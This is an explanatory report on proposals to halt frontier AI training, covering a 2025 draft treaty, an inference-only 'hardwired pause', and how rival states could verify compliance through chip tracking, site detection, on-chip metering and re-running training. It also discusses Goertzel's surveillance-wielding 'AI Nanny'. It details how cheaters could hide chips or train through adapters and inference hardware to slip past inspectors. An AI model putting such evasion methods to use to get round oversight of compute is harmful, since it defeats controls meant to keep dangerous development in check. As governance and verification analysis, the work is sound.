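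Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. They also expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. They describe their numbers as guesses, which governments could change during negotiations or afterwards.

To enforce the thresholds, the participating countries would take several steps:

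1. Police and intelligence agencies find the existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and informers.
2. Owners move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Officials track new chips from the factory so that nobody can smuggle them out of the system.
4. Inspectors check what the chips in monitored facilities are doing. At first they need physical access, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some of the visits.
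5. Governments restrict research that would make the limits ineffective, especially research into better training algorithms.

Scher and colleagues argue that finding old chips matters even though new ones will soon make up most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A thousand hidden H100s, with about a thousandth of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2, could complete a forbidden run in about three weeks.

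An executive council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, but it could later admit other powerful states or ones with particular leverage over AI, which might include the Netherlands because of ASML. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly. They think both founders are essential. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Countries outside the agreement would therefore lose access to AI chips and the means of making them, and could face sanctions or worse if they tried to build superintelligence.

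Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. They suggest starting with information sharing and other confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Arms control agreements have often developed this way.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt but leave the details open. Researchers should have a record, over several years, of solving problems in making AI do what people want. Experts should agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence, and there should be strong protection against misuse and theft. Development might then resume in a single project under international supervision. Political leaders could add conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

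### How far sixteen chips could get

Anyone could own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so the cap is only useful if such a small cluster can't do much. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at its peak, according to Wing VC's *The Inference Unbundling*. That figure applies to arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so suppose the cluster reaches half of it. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, which gives:

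16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 31.5 million ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year

The cluster would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second, so the same run would take two years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the peak speed in their cost estimates, though on newer chips. Some training steps need more precision, so the run would probably take between two and four years.

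| Hardware, at half of peak speed | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 16-bit | 15 days | 4 years |
| 16 H100s, 8-bit | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 H100s, 16-bit | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 1,000 H100s, 8-bit | 3 hours | 12 days |

The cap helps enforce the upper threshold reasonably well but does almost nothing to enforce the lower one. A legal, unmonitored cluster could pass 10²² FLOP in a week or two and repeat the training of GPT-3 in about 14 months. Training without approval would still be illegal, but inspectors who visit only larger facilities would not detect it. This matters little as long as models of that size are much weaker than those already in use.

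Someone could also connect several small clusters. If each ran as efficiently as it would alone, ten of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months, even with 16-bit numbers. In practice they would be slower because, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip has to share its results with the others after each training step. Ordinary internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data center. Developers have found ways to share results less often, so slow connections would hinder this kind of training but not necessarily prevent it.

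The agreement would also have to specify the numerical precision at which to measure chip speed. IFP's estimate of the American advantage ranges from 21 to 49 times, mainly because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. A Blackwell chip could therefore count as more or fewer H100-equivalents depending on the precision chosen, and a country with many of them would prefer the lower count.

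### What the draft agreement depends on

The draft's weakest assumption is that a dangerous model will continue to need a lot of training compute. Scher and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match Grok 4 after five to six years. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, it would take less than three years. A single discovery can also save years of gradual progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

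If governments banned only training, they would have to lower the thresholds every year and eventually monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this, and think it would be wrong even if they could. They therefore want to restrict research as well, although they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a durable halt has to cover algorithms and data along with compute, so that advances in one don't cancel out restrictions on another.

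A model can also become more capable after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how developers can give a model more computation for each answer by letting it reason for longer or choose the best of many attempts. A training threshold doesn't restrict these methods, which can sometimes bring a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP to frontier performance.

Scher and colleagues accept that these developments could undermine their plan, but argue that it would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, and that delay makes the problem harder. They want a halt before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that could automate much of AI research. After that, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more intrusive monitoring. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly concludes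 that controls on training would become less relevant if dangerous systems already existed.

That argument has become more urgent since they wrote it because, according to Anthropic, AI now does much more of the company's research. People still supervise that work, so training limits may still be enough, but governments can no longer assume that they will be enough for long.

A country could also leave the agreement and use its existing chips to build a superintelligence before others could react. Scher and colleagues admit this would be much harder if the chips and chip factories were destroyed, because rebuilding them might take a decade or more. They decided against destroying them so that people could keep using existing AI, and they hope strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough.

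### The hardwired pause

The hardwired pause would get rid of the chips that make a sudden return to training possible, but keep most of the benefits of existing AI. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed it in a working paper in early October 2026. Fithian and Holliday explained the plan to Nautilus and, with Eichengreen, described it in Mint.

Manufacturers would stop making chips suitable for training frontier models and switch to "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. The switch would take time, so governments would have to register nearly all the existing chips and check that nobody was training with them. As inference-only chips became plentiful, owners would retire their training-capable chips. The pause could last ten years or more, during which researchers might still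 use some training-capable chips in "scientific preserves", internationally governed facilities where they would have to declare their work and do it openly.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing too. Holliday told Nautilus that the United States could pause alone for a while, which might get China interested in joining, but the ten-year pause needs both countries.

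The hardwired pause also aims to prevent much larger violations than the 2025 draft does. Fithian says any discussion of verification should start with the scale of cheating that people need to worry about, which for him is a training run that would advance the frontier. In Mint, he and his co-authors say such a run would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and they accept that someone training a small model on a single computer might escape detection. Astra's training used at least 500 times as much chip time as 10²⁴ FLOP requires on H100s, even ignoring that newer chips are faster. A violation of the hardwired pause would therefore be much harder to hide, but the plan has much less margin if small runs become dangerous.

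Companies that already have frontier models would benefit from the pause, because no new competitor could train a better one. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. The 2025 draft would have a similar effect.

### What makes a chip unsuitable for training?

Training a model and running it (inference) share most of their arithmetic. To answer a question, a chip passes the text through the model, multiplying it by the weights at each stage. Training starts the same way, but the chip then works backwards from the error to calculate how each weight should change. To do this, it has to keep many intermediate results, and it then writes the new weights into memory. When thousands of chips train a model together, they also have to exchange results after every step.

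A chip designer could make training impractical by limiting something that only training needs much of, such as arithmetic speed. A model generates its answer one text fragment at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each fragment, so the processor spends most of its time waiting. According to Wing VC, an H100 chip uses only about a twentieth of its peak speed during this stage. Yuan and Long (2026) argue in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that mainstream AI chips have far too much arithmetic capacity and too little memory for generating text. A chip with less arithmetic capacity and more memory could generate text cheaply but would train models slowly.

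Before a model generates text, though, it has to process the user's whole prompt. It can handle all the words at once, which requires fast arithmetic, much as training does. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how manufacturers have begun to use different chips for these two jobs. Nvidia bought the inference unit of the chip company Groq for $20 billion in December 2025, and now sells a system in which Groq's chips generate text while Nvidia's ordinary processors, which can also train models, handle the prompts. Under a hardwired pause, manufacturers would need a different chip for prompts, one fast enough to process long documents but poor at training.

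Slower arithmetic also makes training more expensive without preventing it. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for sale to China under American export rules meant to hold back Chinese training. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory, which makes it good at inference, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* calls it a significant gap in the rules. About seven H20s could in principle do the arithmetic of one H100. Google's latest generation includes a pair of chips, one of them sold for serving models, according to a presentation cited in *SPMW* (2026). That chip is also better suited to inference, but this doesn't rule out using it for training.

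Designers can go further by making the weights impossible to change. The Toronto start-up Taalas has built a chip, the HC1, with the weights of one small language model etched into the silicon. The company claims that the chip generates about 17,000 text fragments per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published independent tests when AI Central described it. The chip needs neither fast external memory nor advanced packaging, so governments could restrict both during a pause and still let companies make chips of this kind. AMD bought Taalas in August 2026, according to a report cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026).

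Etching a frontier model would be much harder. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights on a chip that is already close to the largest size a lithography machine can normally print. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 such chips. The chips would also become obsolete when a better model came out, which has made such hardware unattractive so far. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out that a pause would largely remove that problem, since there would be no new frontier models for ten years.

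### Reinforcement learning on inference-only chips

The distinction between training and inference is least clear in reinforcement learning. Each round consists of three steps:

1. The model attempts a large number of problems.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts.
3. The developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Only the last step requires a chip that is good at training. The attempts are ordinary inference, and they can take up most of the computation. If the attempts and the scoring account for 80% of it, a cheater who ran them on inference-only chips would need only a fifth as many training-capable chips. Relatedly, Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect of inference growth on AI governance depends crucially on whether companies use the extra computation to serve customers or as part of training inside the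 laboratory.

Whether inference-only chips would help a cheater depends mainly on which models they can run:

| Type of chip | Use in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Runs any model but is slow at training | Can generate attempts in every round, because the cheater can load the new weights each time |
| Runs only approved models | Can generate attempts from the approved model, but each adjustment produces a new model that the chip should reject |
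| Has one model's weights etched into it | Can generate attempts only from that model, unless the chip also has changeable weights |

Holliday told Nautilus that manufacturers could set up the chips to run only approved models. He mentions this as a possibility, but it looks essential for reinforcement learning, because without it a cheater would have a huge and growing supply of hardware during the pause for the part of training that takes the most computing power.

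Even etched weights are not completely fixed. The HC1 has some ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that customers can use to adjust the model. A cheater could use the chip to generate attempts at tasks, improve the adapter on a few old training chips, and load it back for the next round. The cheater could even do without the training chips by changing the adapter at random, running the model, and keeping the changes that improve its score. This usually wastes a lot of computation, but computation for inference would be plentiful. To prevent training through adapters, manufacturers would have to remove them or allow only approved ones, and customers would lose an easy way to adapt a model to their own work.

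A cheater could also collect the best answers from an approved model and use them to train another model elsewhere. No chip can prevent this, because the answers are just text. But the cheater would still need hardware that can train models, and the approved model would not get better at producing answers.

The plan seems to work for reinforcement learning if the chips reject unapproved weights, but it is considerably weaker if they don't. Even then, a project that needed a fifth as many chips as Astra's 100,000 would have to hide 20,000 chips, worth about $600 million at the H100's 2025 price. That would be difficult, at least until better methods reduced the number needed.

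Governments could get part of the same effect without new chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that they could temporarily require companies to devote all their computing power to inference for outside customers. A company that generated attempts for its own training would then break the rule, even though generating them is technically inference. But someone would have to keep checking what the chips are doing, whereas chips that can't train need much less supervision. The AI Futures Project sees the measure as a stopgap until there are rules that would let training resume.

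### What the hardwired pause depends on

Holliday thinks the hardest part may be persuading governments to try the plan. Its weakest technical assumption is that advancing the frontier will still require a very large number of chips in ten years. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about 59,000-fold over that time. A training run that now takes hundreds of thousands of chips would then take fewer than 20. A cheater could hide that many in a cupboard, and inspectors could no longer rely on the size of a violation to detect it.

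Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that more efficient training would make cheating easier to hide, and that the length of the pause depends on how fast efficiency improves. They reply that monitoring would continue, and that countries would be in a repeated game, in which a country might lose more from the agreement's collapse than it gained by cheating. This is a reasonable answer for governments, which have a lot to lose, but it is less convincing for a small group that could cheat with a few old chips.

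The pause might slow the improvement in algorithms, because researchers would have less hardware for testing new ones as old chips disappeared. If the annual gain fell from threefold to about 1.6-fold, the total gain over ten years would be about a hundredfold, and a training run that needed 300,000 chips at the start of the pause would still need 3,000 at the end. But nobody knows how much progress depends on large experiments, and existing AI models could be used to look for better algorithms throughout the pause. The 2025 draft addresses this problem by forbidding research into such algorithms.

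Inference capacity would also keep growing. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the total arithmetic speed of AI chips grew 2.6-fold. If training were banned, companies would have even more reason to invest in inference, so they could run more copies of existing models and let them spend longer on each problem. The ban would stop developers from making new frontier models, but AI would probably still become more capable for several years.

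A hardwired pause would eventually make leaving the agreement a slower way to gain an advantage. Under the 2025 draft, a government that expelled the inspectors could start a large training run on the chips it already had. Under a hardwired pause, it would first have to manufacture suitable chips, which would give other countries time to respond, but only years into the pause, once owners had retired most of the old chips. Because the factories would still exist, returning to the old designs might take only a year or two, whereas Scher and colleagues think rebuilding the whole industry could take a decade or more.

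## Could rival states verify that the ban is kept?

The United States and China are unlikely to give up frontier training on trust, so both designs require that each country can check how the other uses its chips. Inspectors would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory onwards, and know what all the monitored chips are being used for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that such a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose the method least likely to be noticed.

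Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that most of the detail concerns monitoring known data centers. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing power.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Under the 2025 draft agreement, owners would have to declare their chips, and governments would compare the declarations with sales records from chip designers and server manufacturers. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of these records. They think even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through channels that left a trace.

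Public information already shows who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to specific companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

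It can be unclear where a chip is even when its owner is known. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for large sites. The total number of chips is also uncertain. Published estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by 50%, so a country's declaration could omit many chips and still look plausible.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes documented evidence that buyers have got round American export controls on chips through resale in third countries. Customs data can expose some of these routes. Ansari also cites Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, who thinks the controls have mostly worked and that diversion is relatively small. But even 1% of 20.2 million chips would be about 200,000, enough for a large violation. Many of the chips with no known owner may belong to companies that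 don't publish their purchases, so these chips aren't in themselves evidence of smuggling.

### Hiding 100,000 chips

A government that hid 100,000 H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about four months, running the chips at half their peak speed. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need up to 70 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that the rest of the servers and the network would bring the total to about 150 megawatts. The building need not be enormous, since by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures 10,000 chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. At that density, 100,000 chips would need about 20,000 square metres, roughly the area of three football pitches.

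A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment is easier to recognise than the building. Sites above 5 to 10 megawatts usually need cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. About 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres would look unusual in a satellite image. Joshua Clymer, who works on AI safety, built a program to find data centers in such images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

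Power lines are another clue. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the lines that supply large users, and that burying a line takes a long time and is itself visible. A heavy load doesn't prove that a site contains AI chips, because aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power around the clock. Inspectors might have to visit all the smelters to make sure that none had become a data center. Such inspections are feasible for very large users. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, though it is probably too low. But a data center using 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 chips, draws no more power than many ordinary businesses, of which there are millions.

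A large site also needs staff. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted every half hour. Staff have to do much of the network repair by hand, which is the main reason Teague and colleagues think an underwater site is an unlikely hiding place. They consider an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, more likely.

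Any technician, builder or supplier who knows about a secret site might report it. The draft agreement would give whistleblowers and their families asylum, forbid retaliation and cancel any contract that required their silence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but they can't say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are.

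### Inspecting a suspected site

If intelligence or an informer pointed to a site, other countries could ask for a challenge inspection. The draft agreement would require the host country to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

One weakness of the procedure is that the executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. But the other country could treat the refusal as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest intermediate responses to ambiguous evidence, such as asking for clarification, demanding closer monitoring, or having a suspect cluster switched off temporarily.

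### Tracking new chips

Tracking new chips is easier than finding existing ones, because few companies can make them. Under the draft agreement, officials would follow each chip from the manufacture of its processor and memory, through packaging, testing and sale, to its installation in a monitored facility. AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips because they have large amounts of fast memory and circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

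Members could normally sell chips to each other, but selling chipmaking equipment would require the council's unanimous approval. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because chips are typically useful for only a few years, while the equipment could supply a country with new chips long after it left the agreement. The council could also limit annual chip production to prevent stockpiling.

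Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory cannot currently make frontier AI chips, because the process is too large and complicated. If chip tracking worked, governments would therefore need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement. The hidden chips would also wear out, though better algorithms could make the remaining ones more useful.

Inspectors then have to check that the chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that this could begin immediately, with inspectors visiting to count the chips and set up cameras. Chips can also be checked remotely, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a coded question and gets the reply two milliseconds later, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari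 reports an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Existing rules depend mostly on developers' own reports, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says these do not replace external verification.

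Training an AI model looks different from running one, even from outside. During training, chips regularly exchange large updates to the weights, whereas servers that only answer questions mostly pass text to each other. Training also tends to draw high, steady power and use the processor and memory in a characteristic pattern. Software has identified training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested the software against people who disguise their work.

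A program that classifies computing jobs with 95% accuracy may still not be accurate enough to verify a ban. Suppose inspectors use it to check 10,000 jobs, 10 of which are forbidden, and it is equally accurate on forbidden and permitted jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 500 permitted ones. Inspectors could use the results to decide where to look, but not to prove a violation.

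Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between servers, so that the chips could run trained models (inference) but not exchange the updates that training needs. This would hinder ordinary training much more than reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes based on such limits would probably be ineffective. Even ordinary training may be possible under these limits, since start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights at normal internet speeds, though it is unclear whether their methods can keep pace with frontier training.

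### Metering and logging on the chip

A meter inside the chip would measure computation directly. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, the chip has an allowance that shrinks with every calculation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops working properly until the authorities issue a new licence. Small security circuits spread across the chip enforce the limit. 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks this estimate may be too low, because protecting the circuits against physical attack also takes space.

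Secure logging needs a chip that runs only approved system software. The software records what the chip does and signs the record with a secret key that the owner can't read or change. Inspectors can then detect a forged or altered log. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the most precise picture of what a chip is doing. But both sides would have to trust the manufacturer. China might suspect that an American company had built in a way to spy on it or switch the chips off, and the United States would have similar doubts about Huawei.

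Devices outside the chip could avoid some of this problem, since experts from both countries could examine them before installation. A network tap copies the data that pass between chips and compares them with the work the owner has declared. Power meters and other sensors estimate the chips' total workload. Some of these devices would also work with existing chips. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) warns that indirect monitoring is hard to make robust against a determined cheater, and favours research on secure chips and trusted computers.

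### Re-running a sample of the work

A developer could prove that a training run was permitted by letting inspectors repeat parts of it:

1. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between.
2. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, so that it can't change the records later.
3. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, start from the saved weights, and repeat the training with the same data.
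4. They check that their result matches the weights the developer saved next.

If inspectors repeat a fraction p of the intervals and k of them are false, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Repeating a sample of the work is much better at catching large violations than small ones. Repeating 1% of it would give a 95% chance of catching a developer who had falsified 300 intervals, but less than a 10% chance of catching one who had falsified 10.

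In practice, the results may not match exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Inspectors have to tolerate these differences without letting a cheater exploit them. Re-running the declared work shows only that it took place, and the chips might have done other work as well. To detect that, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with the total that the sensors indicate. They would need to know how efficiently the chips could have done the declared work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

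### Six layers and resident inspectors

Baker and colleagues propose combining these methods in six layers. One uses security features on the chip, one uses network taps, and one uses power meters and other sensors along with re-running computations. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The scheme covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Each complete layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

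If three verification layers each independently missed 20% of violations, all three would miss the same violation only 0.8% of the time. Real layers would probably fail together more often. Whistleblower programmes and interviews, for example, both depend on the loyalty of the same employees. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until substantial research has been done, so a scheme that started now would have to rely mainly on people.

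AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who work in laboratories and data centers, read digital records, question employees and examine hardware could already make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This is plausible for known sites whose owners have to cooperate, but the argument barely covers hidden sites, and the inspections would require governments to give foreign inspectors very broad access.

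### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware. In the table, "ready" methods have working systems or functional prototypes, and "near-term" methods need engineering but no fundamental research. Methods that "need research" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" methods have no clear route to one.

| Method | Rating | What exists or is missing |
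|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Ready | Providers keep them already, but they don't cover privately owned clusters |
| Software that recognises training | Ready with cooperative owners, near-term against evasion | 95% accuracy in tests, but no systematic tests against disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A US order, since revoked, required them for foreign customers |
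| Power monitoring | Ready for finding large loads, near-term for identifying AI | Sites have meters, but other heavy computing looks similar |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Needs research | H100s have counters for debugging, which are not secure enough |
| Checking a chip's location | Near-term in software, needs research in tamper-resistant hardware | H100s already have suitable security features |
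| Chip registry and trade data | Near-term for the registry, ready for trade data | Customs data exist, but secure chip identifiers need more work |
| Sealed computing environments that certify a chip's work | Needs research | H100s have a version for single chips, not for large training runs |
| Proof of training by re-running | Needs research | Published methods, but none that is both efficient and provably secure |
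| A separate guard processor in a sealed case | Needs research | Detailed designs, but strong physical security could take several years |
| Remote certification and licensing of chips | Near-term with commercial features, needs research to resist a state | Cloud companies use similar features for security |
| Approval of each training run by several governments | Speculative | No prototype |
| On-site inspection | Ready | No technical obstacle, but it takes many people |
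| Refusing customers access to cloud computing | Ready | Providers do this already, but customers can move elsewhere |
| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term for limits on clusters, speculative inside the chip | No chip has such a limit built in |
| Off-switches on the chip | Needs research | Circuit designs |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Needs research, politically speculative | Importing countries would probably object |
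| Export controls | Ready | In force, with some evasion through third countries |
| Licences for large training runs | Ready as a reporting duty, needs research if chips enforce them | European law has a compute threshold |
| Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Ready for equipment and monitoring, near-term for full production controls | ASML already faces export restrictions |

The methods that would help a treaty most, such as on-chip metering and proof of training, are among the least mature. But Ansari thinks chips may not need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors could find. A state could open and alter individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but altering thousands would be extremely expensive. Ansari worries more that a state might hide a flaw in the design or manufacture of every chip.

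Since Ansari's review, engineers have moved some of these ideas closer to working systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two projects as of August 2026. Amodo is building a pilot system that uses network taps and re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers, with a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes its failures and successes. Both projects are still far smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

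### Commercial and military secrets

Inspectors who know more about a company's work can verify it more easily, but they might also steal more. To check a training run properly, they may need its weights, code and data, which are the company's most valuable secrets.

One solution is a small computer cluster that both sides have inspected and secured. The company puts in its records, the inspectors put in their tests, and only the verdict comes out. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" carries one bit of information, while a model with a trillion eight-bit weights contains eight trillion, so even thousands of verdicts would reveal very little of the model. The difficulty is ensuring that nothing else leaves the cluster. Existing chips offer a similar feature called confidential computing, which the UK's AI Security Institute has used in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests, but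 Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable.

Classified data centers are much harder to inspect. A military may want to keep secret what its computers are for, how much it uses them, and what data they contain. Even measurements of power use could reveal when it is preparing an operation. But if the agreement exempted military sites, a government could cheat by training AI there. The draft agreement would discourage owners from keeping AI chips and other computers in the same building, which might help inspectors visit the chips without entering the rest of a military site.

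If the two sides can't agree on how to monitor a group of chips, the draft agreement requires the owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is much easier to check, because chips without power produce no heat and inspectors don't need to see any data. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even if every subtler method fails.

This solution would be expensive for a military that relied on AI, and the government would still have the chips if it left the agreement. Governments might prefer to allow each other a small number of uninspected chips. Each side would then have to assume that the other was using its whole allowance to train models, so the allowance would have to be too small for a dangerous training run.

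Some countries might object to the monitoring itself. Ansari warns that remote off-switches would give the few countries that produce advanced chips, especially the United States, power over everyone who imports them. Petrie and colleagues have suggested requiring several governments to consent before certain training runs could proceed, but nobody has worked out the details.

### What size of violation could states detect now?

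Whether rival states could verify the ban depends on how many chips it would take to break it. The training times below assume H100s running at half their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's training compute | Could other states find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 4 months | Probably, though they couldn't completely rule out successful concealment |
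| 10,000 | 2 days | 3 years | Mostly, unless the owner hides it deliberately |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years | Not reliably |
| 100 | 8 months | 320 years | Hardly at all from outside, so they would need records or an informer |

States could therefore probably detect the violations that the hardwired pause is meant to prevent, which would take hundreds of thousands of chips. They would be much less sure of detecting violations of the limits in the 2025 draft, which 1,000 hidden chips would be enough to break. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments could find sites of that size, and expect finding them to become quite difficult below 100 chips. Enforcing their limit of 16 chips would depend much more on domestic police, sales records and informers than on satellites.

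Existing methods would be enough to begin monitoring new chips and inspecting known data centers. Secure on-chip features would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then four more years for the new chips to become widespread enough. Scher and colleagues expect development to take two to five years, but think engineers could add the features to existing chips in another one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips. Less secure versions might be available within months. On either estimate, a halt that began today would have to rely on resident inspectors and switched-off chips for at least its first three years.

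## How far would monitoring depend on AI tools?

Monitoring a ban would produce more satellite images, power records, chip logs and program code than inspectors could review, so they would probably need AI to help sort through them. This would be a problem if only a strong AI could monitor closely enough to enforce the ban, because governments would then have to build the technology they had banned.

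According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, an early proposal came from Carl Shulman, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. He suggested that narrow AIs and early AGIs could analyse the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping to make sure that nobody was developing a more advanced AGI. Machines could also search a rival's secrets for treaty violations without endangering the secrets, if they could report only violations. A ban on strong AI would rule out the early AGIs, so narrow AI and existing models would have to be good enough for monitoring.

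Sotala and Yampolskiy thought political opinion was unlikely to support a far-reaching surveillance network because of AGI alone. They thought the need for such a network depends on how easily someone could develop AGI in secret.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an AI that would do much more than analyse data. It would keep dangerous technology under control while people worked out how to create a superintelligence that they actually wanted. This "AI Nanny" would have four main components:

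- general intelligence somewhat above the human level
- connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world
- control of a huge number of robots
- a design that makes it choose whatever actions best serve an explicit set of goals

Goertzel's 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes an AI Nanny whose goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its mission. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, quickly making itself more intelligent, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. The article also considers a Nanny that would prevent dramatically superhuman AI for ever.

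Goertzel thinks that nobody can halt technical progress, and that this progress lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage. He expects humans to become less and less able to monitor such threats by themselves. An AI Nanny also seems to him much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays safe while it improves itself.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagree with this last point. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they argue that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a safe superintelligence. This seems right for a machine that controls robots and surveillance systems everywhere, because a small mistake in its goals could be impossible to correct. Goertzel admits that the project would be risky. He thinks the difficulty depends on the design, and would be greater if the designers didn't understand the system's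 internal representations well. Today's models are poorly understood in this way. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal.

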